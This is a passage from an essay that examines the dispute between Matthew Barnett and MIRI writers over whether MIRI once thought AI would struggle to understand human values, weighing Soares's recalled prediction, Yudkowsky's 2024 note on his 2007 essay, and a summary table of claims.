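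The statement that a superintelligence would obviously understand people doesn't answer this, because it leaves open what weaker systems would understand, and when. Bensinger argued instead that better language skills would make alignment look much easier only if MIRI had believed that poor language skills were a big part of the difficulty. If it had, somebody ought to be able to find Yudkowsky or Soares saying so in the previous twenty years. This is a reasonable argument from silence, since both men wrote a great deal about alignment. It works against the critics who thought MIRI expected machines to be bad at English, but it is much weaker against Barnett, who was asking about the function.

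### Soares's remembered prediction

Soares also said he remembered making a correct prediction. "If memory serves," he wrote, he had talked in late 2021 or early 2022 to some people from OpenAI, or perhaps Anthropic, who suggested testing whether language models have trouble with ethical questions. He predicted that the models would have no more trouble with these than with any other kind of question. He said this made him feel pretty good about treating GPT-4's answers as weak evidence.

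He cited no email or notes, and he wasn't sure of the company or the year. The conversation may well have happened as he describes it, since he was clear about his uncertainty and the prediction fits the revised abstract of his paper. But nobody can check his account unless someone else who was there comes forward, so it counts as an undocumented recollection.

Another participant objected that the date was too late to help Soares, because GPT-3 had appeared in 2020 and Barnett was describing a change of view between about 2007 and 2023. The participant suggested that Soares had already finished changing his mind by late 2021 and so was no longer surprised.

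The objection is right that the memory can't prove what Soares expected in 2015, because a prediction from 2021 could only show that GPT-4 didn't surprise him. But its claim that he had already changed his mind goes too far, because the two sides disagree about whether he ever needed to.

### The note above the 2007 essay

*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* now opens with a note signed "EY, May 2024". In it, Yudkowsky says that people are misrepresenting the essay as proof that he or MIRI thought superintelligences would find it very difficult to understand or predict human values. He calls this obviously false. He writes that the example is "not about an Artificial Intelligence literally at all" and that the essay is about the complexity of what an AI would have to want.

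He signed and dated the note and kept it separate from the essay, so readers can easily tell the two apart. But he wrote it more than sixteen years after the essay and about seven months after Barnett's post, so it is a retrospective account of what the essay meant, even though it sits above the original, where new readers will see it first.

Barnett couldn't tell whether the note was about him, and replied that if it was, it denied something he had never said. Some people had made the claim it denied, since Barnett had acknowledged that people outside MIRI sometimes attributed the cruder view to MIRI. Another reason the note has little effect on his argument is that, as one participant pointed out, his post uses the 2007 essay only in passing, and most of his evidence concerns what MIRI thought around 2016 and 2017.

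Other readers objected that the essay is obviously a parable about AI, and the early comments support them. When a reader doubted that anybody would build such a badly designed device, Yudkowsky answered that a powerful enough Outcome Pump could wish stronger pumps into existence, causing an explosion of power that trial and error could not control. He later argued something very similar about self-improving AI in his debate with Hanson. In an exchange that apparently dates from 2013, long before modern language models, several readers assumed that the genie stood for an AI.

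The objection applies to the note's most emphatic sentence, but not to its main point. Yudkowsky wrote "literally", and the same note connects the essay to what an artificial superintelligence would need to value. But a story can be about AI without being about an AI's failure to understand, and the 2013 exchange supports him on this. One reader argued that a superintelligence would have to know what people mean, so people could just tell it to do what they mean. Another replied that it would understand their intentions but have no reason to care about them, and that a programmer who wanted it to care would first have to put the idea of an intention into code. Neither was speaking for MIRI, but readers of the essay were already separating understanding from motivation, and they also treated specification as a difficulty.

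A reviewer of Barnett's post made a more general complaint about authors who say what their old work meant. He argued that someone who read Yudkowsky's early essays in 2024 knows their contents better than someone who read them in 2008, because the more recent reader doesn't depend on an old memory. He may be right about what the essays literally say, and authors are as likely as anyone to remember their old views as closer to their present ones. But a recent reader knows about GPT-4, and may see a prediction about language models in an essay whose author had never imagined one. The same reviewer also recalled that in 2007 "we" thought it would be impossible to extract human values safely into a convenient form, but he didn't cite a text for this.

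### What the texts settle

| Statement about MIRI's past view | Verdict | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A superintelligence would not understand human values | Contradicts | Technical agenda; revised abstract of Soares's paper |
| Only motivation was hard | Contradicts | Soares's 2017 talk; Bensinger's "nontrivial" |
| Specifying goals was a research problem of its own | Matches | Taylor and colleagues |
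| AI would handle language well only at a late stage | Matches | Bensinger's concession; Yudkowsky's 2010 comment |
| A function as good as an average person's judgement would be hard to get, and a large step towards alignment | Not comparable | The old texts set a different standard or none |

Barnett needs the last statement for GPT-4 to count heavily against MIRI. At one point he wrote only that MIRI had called the problem "hard, or at least non-trivial", and Bensinger's own description concedes that MIRI called it non-trivial. They still disagree about the size of the problem. Soares wrote in 2023 that choosing something worth optimising for was less than 20% of the problem, but he gave no earlier record of that figure.

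The old texts may not answer the question because their writers had no reason to ask it. Before language models, nobody had a system that could discuss moral dilemmas sensibly while its makers remained unsure what goals it had, if any. Skinner's warning about crediting old writers with later distinctions therefore applies to everyone in the dispute. Yudkowsky made a similar complaint when Barnett said the 2007 essay portrayed a problem of "outer alignment", which now means choosing the right goal for an AI, as opposed to getting the AI to adopt it. Yudkowsky pointed out that somebody else had invented the term years after the essay. Barnett replied that he was using the term only to label a problem that the essay clearly describes.

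About a year after his post, Barnett wrote that his language had been careless and that he should not have adopted MIRI's framing of the problem. He restated his main idea as a claim that many people who discussed AI safety around 2015, especially on LessWrong, expected designers to give an AI a specific goal, which it would follow literally, with disastrous results. He thought this worry was misguided for current language models, because they usually do what their users intend. The new claim covers many more people than the old one, so quotations from three MIRI writers can't establish it. Testing it would require sampling LessWrong posts from those years and counting how many contain the belief.

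The argument produced one new dated record, a prediction by Soares. Barnett had asked for something that people can do but AI models still couldn't do by a year such as 2028. Soares proposed having a model say what superintelligent machines should do, after training it only on text from before 1991 or on text with everything by the AI safety community removed. He didn't expect the upcoming models, trained this way, to arrive at something like the indirect goals that Yudkowsky and others had proposed. He said this only tangentially tested the ability they were arguing about, because such proposals contain very little of what is worth optimising for.
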